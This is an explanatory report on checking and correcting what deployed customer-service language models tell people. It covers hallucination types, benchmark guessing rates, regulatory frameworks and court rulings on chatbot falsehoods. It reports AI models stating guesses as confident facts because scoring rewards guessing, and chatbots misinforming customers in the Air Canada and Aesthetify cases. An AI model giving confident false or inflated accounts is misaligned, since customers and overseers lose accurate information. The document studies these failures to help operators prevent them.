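# Checking and correcting what a deployed language model says to customers

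## What output governance is, and why control of data and access is not enough

Output governance means checking, measuring and correcting what an AI system tells people once it is in use. The systems covered here are customer-facing assistants, which use a language model to answer questions about orders, refunds or accounts, usually without anyone reading the answer before the customer does. Input governance complements this by controlling the training data, connected documents, permissions and prompts that go into the system. The operator, which is the organisation that offers the assistant to the public, is responsible for both, regardless of who built the model.

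Input governance is not enough. Even if every document is correct and the assistant can reach only the documents it should, it can give a false answer because of how it composes its text.

### How an assistant composes an answer

The language model is at the centre of the system. Its developer trained it to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then trained it further to hold a helpful conversation. What it learned about the world is stored in billions of numerical settings, with no date or source attached, and the operator usually cannot inspect or edit it.

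The operator builds the rest of the system around the model. Each conversation begins with standing instructions that the customer does not see, such as to be polite, discuss only the operator's products and rely on the passages supplied. When a question arrives, a search program finds passages in the operator's documents that resemble it and adds the few best matches to the question. This step is called retrieval, and the whole system is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then receives the instructions, passages and question as one text and writes a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time.

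In that final step, a language model works out how likely each possible next word is, given everything that came before, whereas a web page displays whatever number the staff typed into it. A passage containing "30 days" makes "30" very likely but not certain. The customer's wording and what the model absorbed in training also affect the odds. An instruction to use only the supplied passages shifts the odds too, but the model can still produce something the passages don't support.

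### A retailer with clean data

A hypothetical retailer has a support assistant that gives 100,000 answers a week. The retailer has just cut its return period from 60 days to 30. Staff updated the returns page the same morning, removed every old copy, and confirmed that the assistant can search the current page and nothing it shouldn't see. An audit of the inputs would find no fault, but the assistant still tells some customers that they have 60 days.

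This could happen in several ways, none of which would leave a record in the document store. A customer asks, "Can I still send back the boots I bought last month?", and the search program fetches passages about boots and postage but misses the returns page. The model then supplies a return period from old web pages in its training data. Or the search finds the right page, which also lets earlier orders keep the old 60 days, and the model applies that exception to everyone. Or the customer writes, "I know I have 60 days, but where do I send it?", and the model answers the question and repeats the 60 days.

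If one answer in a thousand misstates the return period, the (invented) retailer misinforms 100 customers a week. Some of them will send a parcel back on day 45 and expect a refund, and a court may side with them. Staff can't read every answer, because at one minute each, the week's 100,000 answers would take nearly 1,670 hours, or more than forty people working full time.

### What each kind of control can catch

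*Two sides of Generative AI risk management*, a law-firm commentary (McQuillen, Burrett and Potter, 2025), divides the field the same way, into the risk in what an organisation feeds a model and the risk in what the model returns. The table lists the usual controls on each side. Provenance, in the second row, means a record of where a document came from and who approved it. A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can judge true or false on its own. A verified source is a document or database that the operator has approved as correct for a stated subject and period.

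| Control | Can catch | Cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Input: data quality | Errors and expired versions in the documents | A correct document that the model misreports |
| Input: provenance | Documents that nobody approved | An approved document that is wrong |
| Input: permissions | Private material within the assistant's reach | False statements about permitted material |
| Input: prompt filters | Manipulative questions; personal data that customers type in | False answers to ordinary questions |
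| Output: checking and blocking | Claims that a verified source contradicts or does not support | Errors in the verified source itself |
| Output: measuring | How often false answers occur, and whether the rate is rising | Individual false answers outside the sample |
| Output: correcting | False statements that customers have already read | False statements that nobody has found |

McQuillen and colleagues mainly recommend human validation for false outputs, meaning that people review and verify what the model produces. That is sensible for their main case, an employee who asks a model for a draft and can check it before using it. It is poorly suited to a support assistant, because the only person who routinely sees the answer is the customer, who asked because they did not know it.

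### Three origins of a false answer

Suppose a customer of the invented retailer complains that she was promised 60 days. That promise could have arisen in three different ways, and each needs a different fix.

The source may be wrong or out of date. If the staff had forgotten to update the returns page, the assistant would have reported it faithfully and misled everyone who asked. McQuillen and colleagues call a version of this problem the "trust trap", in which users assume that retrieved information is accurate and complete when the answer draws on stale or partial documents. The remedy is to correct the input, in this case the returns page, which also corrects the answers that rely on it. An output check that compares answers with the same page can't catch the error, because the answer and the page agree.

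The model can also misreport a correct source. For example, the returns page gives 30 days, the passage reaches the model, and the answer gives 60. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), calls output that contradicts the source document intrinsic hallucination. Input governance has nothing to correct here, since the inputs were already right. Rewriting the page more plainly may help, but an operator would only know to do that after somebody noticed the error in an answer. A checker, meaning any program or model that judges whether a source supports a claim, has a fair chance of catching the error because the answer contradicts the page. The same comparison works when retrieval missed the returns page, provided that the checker looks up the page itself and does not rely on the passages the model received.

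Finally, there may be no source that covers the question. For example, a customer might ask whether the 30 days stop running during a postal strike. The retailer has never written a rule on this, so the model makes up a plausible one. Alansari and Luqman call such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and point out that they can be true. In their example, an answer correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, then adds the year she finished the manuscript, which the reference text does not mention. A checker can therefore report that the claim about postal strikes is unsupported, but not that it is false. Once somebody notices the gap, input governance can fill it by adding the missing rule. But customers will always ask questions that the policy team did not anticipate, so the operator also needs a way to stop the assistant from answering them, or to pass them to a person.

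The word "hallucination" blurs these differences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, whereas Alansari and Luqman's definition also includes statements that external evidence does not support. A statement can have either fault without the other. An assistant that repeats "60 days" from a stale page makes a false statement that the page fully supports, while a lucky guess about postal strikes is true but unsupported. "Supported" means only that a given source backs the claim, which is all that a document check can test.

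### Why models state guesses as facts

A person at a help desk who does not know a rule will often go and ask, but a language model frequently produces a definite answer instead, in the same assured tone as a correct one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation. OpenAI, where most of the researchers work, also set it out for general readers in a post.

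The first part concerns training on text. With enough examples, a model stops making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but arbitrary facts follow none. OpenAI compares learning such facts to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could do reliably because nothing in the picture determines the date. A shop's return period is a fact of this kind, since nothing about the retailer implies 30 days rather than 28 or 60. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. A model answering from memory may therefore do tolerably on a household-name chain and badly on a regional one.

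The second part concerns the tests developers use to compare models, most of which count only right answers. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right. On such a test, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score, even at the 1-in-365 odds of naming a stranger's birthday. If the test deducts one point for each wrong answer, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. If it deducts nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have in effect optimised their models for the test without deductions.

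OpenAI illustrates this with two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. OpenAI proposes rescoring the main tests so that confident errors lose more points than admissions of uncertainty.

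An operator cannot change how the industry's tests are scored, but it can avoid repeating the mistake in its own. If a retailer rates its assistant by the share of conversations it finishes without a human colleague, the rating includes no penalty for wrong answers.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software and other professional subjects. The model gets no documents or search tools. It is told to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than answering wrongly. A second language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 private questions and still allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence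 Benchmarking*.

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (incorrect, partial and declined). It measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often that happens. By this formula, o4-mini's SimpleQA result would be 75 out of 76, or 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 26 out of 78, or 33%.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate of guessing at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some leading models therefore guess at more than ten times the rate of others released within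 months of them.

Combined with accuracy, those rates give the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of all questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the remaining 52% and comes to about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. For Claude Opus 5.5, the published scores imply roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. It has the most right answers of the three but also the most wrong ones, because it seldom declines to answer. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct, also seldom declines. Its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

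So neither a model's capability nor its size is enough to predict its rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. Settings also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

None of these percentages is the error rate of a support assistant, because the invented retailer's assistant normally has the returns page to consult and the tested models had no documents. The figures are a reason to prefer one model over another for cases where retrieval fails or no document covers the question. They are also evidence against relying on a popular input control, the standing instruction "if you are not sure, say so", which many operators treat as sufficient. In the set-up that Jackson and colleagues describe, every model had received an instruction to that effect, and many guessed anyway.

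### The case for putting inputs first

There is a good argument that output governance gets too much credit, because a checker can be no better than the document it checks against. Alansari and Luqman find that detection methods based on retrieval are "extremely sensitive to the quality of external knowledge". If the invented retailer had left 60 days on its returns page, its checker would pass every false answer of 60 days, flag any correct answer of 30, and report an error rate close to zero. That is arguably worse than having no checker, because the low error rate would falsely reassure managers. Correcting the page would also take only minutes, whereas checking answers continues for as long as the assistant is in use.

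This is a strong argument for repairing neglected documents before buying a checker. It does not show that good documents are enough, because even with perfect documents, the model can misreport a source and customers can ask questions the documents don't cover.

The case for controlling inputs is even stronger for private data. McQuillen and colleagues warn that broad retrieval permissions can expose personnel records or financial forecasts in answers even when nobody asks for them. A checker that compares claims with sources will approve an answer that leaks a salary, because the figure is true and matches the personnel file. A separate filter can search outgoing text for card numbers or other fixed patterns, but it will probably miss a paraphrased complaint about a named employee. Withdrawing the permission is simpler and more reliable, because the model then cannot retrieve the file.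 Only prevention is a full remedy, because the retailer cannot undo the disclosure of another person's address the way it can write to a customer to correct a return period.

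## What governance frameworks ask about inputs and about outputs

Legislation, voluntary standards and, for a bank, its supervisor determine whether an operator must do more than clean up its documents and permissions. A common complaint that all three regulate data but neglect what the system tells people is about half right.

### The EU AI Act, article by article

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, or safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

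Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and launches it under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. An organisation can be both. The hypothetical retailer is a provider if it built its assistant on another company's model, but only a deployer if it subscribes to a vendor's finished product.

| Article | Who must act | Operative words | Side | Systems covered |
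|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Provider | Data sets "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, "free of errors" | Input | High-risk only |
| 15, accuracy | Provider | "an appropriate level of accuracy" | Output | High-risk only |
| 26, use | Deployer | "monitor the operation" of the system; supply "relevant" input data | Both | High-risk only |
| 50, disclosure | Mainly provider | People "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" | Output, but about identity, not truth | Any system that deals directly with people |
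| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data | Output | High-risk only |
| 73, incidents | Provider | "report any serious incident" | Output | High-risk only |

By a simple count, then, the Act leans towards outputs, but it covers inputs in more detail. Article 10 covers where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what they assumed, and which biases and gaps they looked for. Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate" and obliges the provider to declare the level and metric in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum and no method for scoring free-text answers. A provider that declared 6% of its answers wrong would have met the duty to declare, but it would still be unclear whether 94% was "appropriate".

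Article 73 requires reports only of serious incidents. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The retailer that tells 100 customers a week the wrong return period would not have to report these errors, even if its assistant were high-risk.

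Article 15 does not bind anyone yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. The Parliament's stated reason is that the necessary standards and support measures should be in place first. Providers would look to those technical standards, which are late, for the detail that Article 15 leaves out. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine kept its original starting date of 2 August 2026.

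### Whether the Act requires a service chatbot to be accurate

People often summarize the Act as requiring an ordinary chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, but not to give correct answers. This summary is accurate for the hypothetical retailer's assistant.

Article 50 requires the provider to ensure that customers are told they are dealing with an AI system, so a retailer that subscribes to a finished product depends on its vendor to have built the notice in. No notice is required where this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Providers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Like the notice, the mark concerns where the text came from, not whether it is true.

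Annex III does not list customer service, so it does not bring customer service systems under Article 15's accuracy requirements. The amendment narrowed the safety-component route to Article 15 by excluding systems used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" or "convenience", unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A system that answers questions about boots and refunds falls within that exclusion.

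Other parts of the Act do apply to ordinary systems, but none fills the gap. Article 5 prohibits purposefully deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, which does not cover a model that misreads a returns page. Developers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, and those with the most capable models also have duties on systemic risk. Every provider and deployer must now "take measures to support" its staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

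So the inference is sound, but only for what the assistant does today and only under this Act. If the retailer also used the assistant to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use would be on the Annex III list, and the high-risk duties would apply to it from December 2027. Other law can make an operator liable for a false statement, and data-protection law, which the amendment leaves intact, gives people a right to have wrong data about themselves corrected.

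The amendment itself contains a much stricter output duty. It adds two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover even image generators not intended for this purpose, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. The recitals, which explain the law's intent, mention output controls, content filters and a procedure for acting on complaints. The prohibitions apply whether or not the system is high-risk.

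The law therefore requires prevention, detection and correction of outputs for one kind of harm. Legislators could have drafted a similar rule for false statements to consumers, but did not. Even this strict rule sets no numerical threshold. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

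In the United States, the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its guidance on outputs is that organisations should monitor how a system behaves in production and have a post-launch plan that includes user feedback, incident response and a way to override the system. The framework explicitly leaves risk tolerance, meaning how much risk is acceptable, to the organisation.

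NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, applied the framework to generative models in 2024. It lists "confabulation", false content that a system presents with confidence, as a separate risk. The profile suggests that an organisation check its inputs by verifying where its training data came from and whether the material used for retrieval is sound. It also suggests checking outputs by reviewing and verifying the sources and citations in the system's answers, both before launch and during ongoing monitoring.

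That last suggestion comes close to output governance as defined here. A retailer following it would still need to decide how many answers to review, who or what should judge them, and what share may be wrong before someone intervenes.

NIST has since documented that the field has no settled answers to such questions. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected what practitioners find difficult about monitoring AI systems in use. Their centre at NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 invited outsiders and one with 157 participants. The report gives the total as "over 250", although these figures add up to 216, and its acknowledgements mention about 200 external experts. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through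 citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme.

The sorting produced six categories of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system continues to work as intended.
- **Operations:** whether it maintains a consistent service across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether it is transparent to people and of high quality.
- **Security:** where it is open to attack and misuse.
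- **Compliance:** whether it adheres to laws, standards and directives.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects promote human flourishing.

A false answer about returns falls mainly under functionality monitoring. Rao and colleagues found that people were more troubled by how to monitor functionality than by what to monitor, and that the reverse was true for compliance.

The most basic obstacle is missing ground truth, a trusted set of correct answers to compare with. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and others, who write that such labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" once a system is in use. A retailer is better placed than most because it can check answers to the most common questions against its returns page, but it has no such reference for the question about the postal strike.

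Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", levels of departure from normal performance that would trigger a review or correction, and asked whether anyone had established the baselines for measuring such departures. Rao and colleagues class this as a gap (something under-explored) and missing ground truth as a barrier (a known obstacle). One participant added that even after monitoring finds an anomaly, the plan for responding is unclear.

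Logs can be hard to match up because the parts of a system often run in different places. In the retailer's case, the chat window, the search program and the model might each belong to a different company. To find out why a customer read "60 days", staff would need to match her question with the passages the search program retrieved and the answer the model gave.

Cost and privacy both give operators reasons to monitor less. Participants reported that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its expense, and that human review adds to that expense. They also asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs while preserving users' privacy. Customers type addresses, order numbers and sometimes medical reasons for a return into a support chat, so a reviewer who opens a conversation to check an answer may also see private information.

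Participants described an underlying lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. This finding is notable because a standards institute published it, and it is the best evidence that the instructions are missing from the frameworks and were not overlooked through careless reading.

This evidence is limited, though. NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations are near-verbatim notes, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring are likely to be those who find it difficult. The work shows which problems practitioners raise, not how many operators have them or how severe they are. It also dates from spring 2025, and the tools on sale have changed since then. Better tools would make checking easier, but operators would still need to know how many false answers they may tolerate.

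### ISO/IEC 42001

Operators that want a certificate to show business customers often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. An auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, reviews its own performance and corrects what goes wrong.

The standard covers both inputs and outputs. One group of controls in its annex concerns data, including its quality, provenance and preparation. Other controls concern monitoring a system in operation, logging events and telling users about incidents. The organisation chooses the controls that suit its risks and justifies the ones it leaves out. It also decides what to measure and how.

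A certificate is therefore good evidence that somebody at the retailer is responsible for monitoring the assistant and holds regular reviews, but weak evidence that the assistant's answers are correct. Two retailers with error rates of one in a thousand and one in twenty could both pass the audit if each followed its own procedure.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks have the longest experience of checking what models produce, because they have relied for decades on statistical models of credit and market risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that had been the main American text for fifteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the same guidance. Many articles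 on AI governance still cite SR 11-7 as current.

This guidance covers outputs in more detail than anything above. It describes "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. If a credit model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank waits and counts the defaults. The bank may adjust or rebuild the model if errors stay outside its "established performance thresholds". It then uses ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors.

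A footnote excludes generative models, including chatbots, and agentic models (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's general risk practices should still determine the controls on them. The definition of a model also suggests that chatbots fall outside the guidance, since it covers methods that produce "quantitative estimates", and an explanation of an overdraft fee is not a quantitative estimate. Even for the models it covers, the guidance creates no enforceable standard, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

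The method is also hard to carry over in practice because a borrower's default eventually appears in the bank's own records, whereas a false sentence in a chat leaves no such trace. A customer who is wrongly told she has until Friday to dispute a payment may miss the real deadline and never complain. Someone has to look for the error, which again raises the ground-truth problem.

The regulators knew that their guidance left a gap. The OCC's bulletin on the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

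In September, the umbrella group of state bank regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI. The state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, *American Banker*).

In November 2026 the national regulator followed with a framework for examiners (OCC, 2026), which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and lists customer service among the uses it covers. It calls these systems "super intelligence", a label that covers everything American law previously called artificial intelligence, so an examiner may apply it to a modest chatbot. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier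 than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the metrics, thresholds and escalation used in performance monitoring may vary with the consequences of the use, its autonomy and how fast it changes. Monitoring may address both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm".

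That second clause is useful well beyond banking. An assistant with 99.9% accuracy has the same score whether its errors concern branch opening hours or the deadline for reporting fraud. The framework doesn't specify where a bank should set a threshold, and it uses "may" and "could" throughout. Morrison Foerster notes that it establishes no expectations, standards or requirements for banks. A bank can still use it to see what an examiner might ask about.

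### How far the complaint is justified

The AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the bank guidance all provide for monitoring a system after launch, so "input-focused" is the wrong description of what they contain. NIST's profile even includes checking the sources that a model cites.

It is fair to complain that the frameworks give operators more help with inputs than with outputs. A compliance officer can turn Article 10 into a checklist and complete most of it before launch, using documents on file. Checking for "an appropriate level of accuracy" requires a definition of a false answer, a sample of conversations, something to compare them with and a limit on false answers, and the frameworks leave most of that to the operator. A retailer with a limited budget will probably do the checklist first, and may do nothing else.

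None of the frameworks gives an acceptable error rate, which is defensible because no single figure could suit every use. Several of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed make this point about monitoring in general, and it clearly applies to assistants used by businesses as different as shoe shops and banks. EU law does set a maximum permissible error for shop scales, but a kilogram is the same in every shop, while what counts as a wrong answer varies between businesses.

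The defence explains why there is no common number, but not why so few operators have to produce their own. Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring this, since it makes declaring accuracy levels a duty, but it will apply only to high-risk systems and only from the end of 2027. An ordinary retailer could meet its disclosure duty under the Act, adopt the NIST framework and obtain an ISO certificate without publishing how often its assistant is wrong.

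So the operator has to choose its own limits, and these should differ by kind of answer because some mistakes cost customers more than others. A wrong return period may cost a customer the price of a pair of boots, while wrong opening hours cost only a bus fare.

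## Deciding which statements must be checked

Court rulings are a better guide than the frameworks to which statements must be checked, because each ruling concerns a specific false statement and somebody it harmed. Most of the rulings are recent, several can still be appealed, and they come from different areas of law, but the courts agree on much of what an operator is responsible for.

### A refund the airline did not offer

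Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

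In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. For the claim to succeed, the airline must have owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Moffatt must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found the duty of care in the ordinary relationship between company and customer. He found negligence because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He found the reliance reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is right and another wrong.

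Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

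The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada neither explained how its chatbot worked nor produced the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore never had to say what reasonable care would require. An operator that could show regular checks and prompt corrections would have an argument that Air Canada did not make. The ruling also doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, expect South African courts to reason similarly but know of no reported case there that has tested the point.

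### A clinic with accurate web pages

A German case comes closer to the hypothetical retailer with clean data. The two directors of Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, are doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, but neither man has completed specialist training. The company's web pages had never claimed that they had, and the consumer association that sued did not dispute this.

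On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company. The judges regarded the chatbot as a technical means for the company to talk to potential patients, and its answers as the company's own commercial conduct. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with Moffatt because both rejected the idea that a chatbot is a third party. The ruling was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

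The company had argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers. The court thought this irrelevant to a company's own conduct, but still answered that people considering cosmetic surgery will obviously ask about the surgeon's qualifications. After the complaint, the company added an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the chatbot from calling anyone a specialist, and the judges concluded that it could have done the same before launch. By the same reasoning, an operator can test the chatbot before launch on questions that customers are bound to ask and where a wrong answer would matter.

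The court did not decide whether an operator is also responsible for a falsehood that a leading question provokes. A customer of the (invented) retailer asks such a question when she writes, "I know I have 60 days, but where do I send it?" Until a court settles the matter, the retailer should assume that it is responsible for the reply, since she believes what she wrote and isn't trying to trick anyone.

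### False statements about somebody else

Moffatt and the Hamm case concern what a company's chatbot said about the company's own services. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered false statements about other companies. In January 2026, two Google searches combined the name of a publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Each search returned an AI Overview, a summary that a language model composes from web pages, above the links. Both summaries began with "Yes" and ended with advice for victims. Between them, they accused the publishing house, and in one version its subsidiary too, of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding money already paid, and changing names to avoid being traced. The model had confused the publishers with unrelated firms, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning that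 did not mention the publishers.

German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to whatever it links to, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. On 28 May the Munich court instead held Google directly liable and prohibited it from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the overview presented the results in its own words and under its own headings, using a system that only Google controls. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. If these were not Google's own statements, the publishers would have had little recourse, because they couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made, and Google would have had to act only against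 obvious falsehoods.

Google replied that users can see the links and know that they should check what an AI tells them. The court agreed that users can check, but did not accept that this removes liability. German press law already protects people from false headlines, because many readers see only the front page. The judges applied the same rule to an overview that makes sense by itself and carries no warning that it may be unreliable. They also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link. A prominent warning might have made some difference, since the judges mentioned its absence, but an operator shouldn't rely on one. The Hamm court rejected a similar argument about what consumers know, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

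The court's most useful finding for an operator is that Google could have compared its overview with the pages the overview drew on, even if judging other people's websites is difficult. A checker makes the same comparison. The court left open whether the duty to compare begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google argued that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave the court no evidence. A retailer would find that argument even harder to make, because its assistant draws on a few dozen pages that its own staff wrote.

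After the first letter, on 2 February, Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publishers to the form. The publishers said that a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Later the overviews changed, and one warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google argued that a revision through machine learning had removed the danger of repetition. The court disagreed, because the wording varies from search to search and Google could not rule out that the old claims would return. Google had also not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did, which is the usual way to resolve such a claim in Germany. So if staff retype the question and the error does not appear, that is weak evidence that it has gone.

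Two of the publishers' claims failed for reasons that help with the ranking below. One concerned the overview's statement that the publisher worked with a particular debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they did not. By contrast, Google had to prove that the damaging factual statements were true, and complaints by unknown reviewers were not enough. The other failed claim concerned the suggestion that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means, which neither text stated. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not prohibit an inference that readers draw for themselves.

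Google told Reuters on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Its spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal ruling has appeared since, and the injunction is an interim order.

In Moffatt, Rivers asked whether the airline had been careless, so good checking could have been a defence. LG München I did not need to ask this before issuing the German orders, because a claimant who only wants a false statement stopped does not have to prove fault. Checking reduces the number of false answers that reach anyone, but a careful operator can still receive such an order over a single false answer.

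### Rulings that went Google's way

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume company wanted to prohibit overviews that named cheap imitations of its brands, but LG Berlin II (2026) refused. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees the overview as a "new search result format" and does not expect Google to be making its own statements. It also held that Google has no decisive influence on the content, which depends on what other people have published. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the two rulings as opposites, and they are opposites on both of these points.

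The conflict is narrower than it looks, however. The Berlin case was about trade mark law, under which Google would be liable only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. Nobody complained that the overviews were false, and they summarised web pages that did compare the perfumes with imitations. A higher court could follow Berlin where an overview reports its sources faithfully and Munich where it adds to them.

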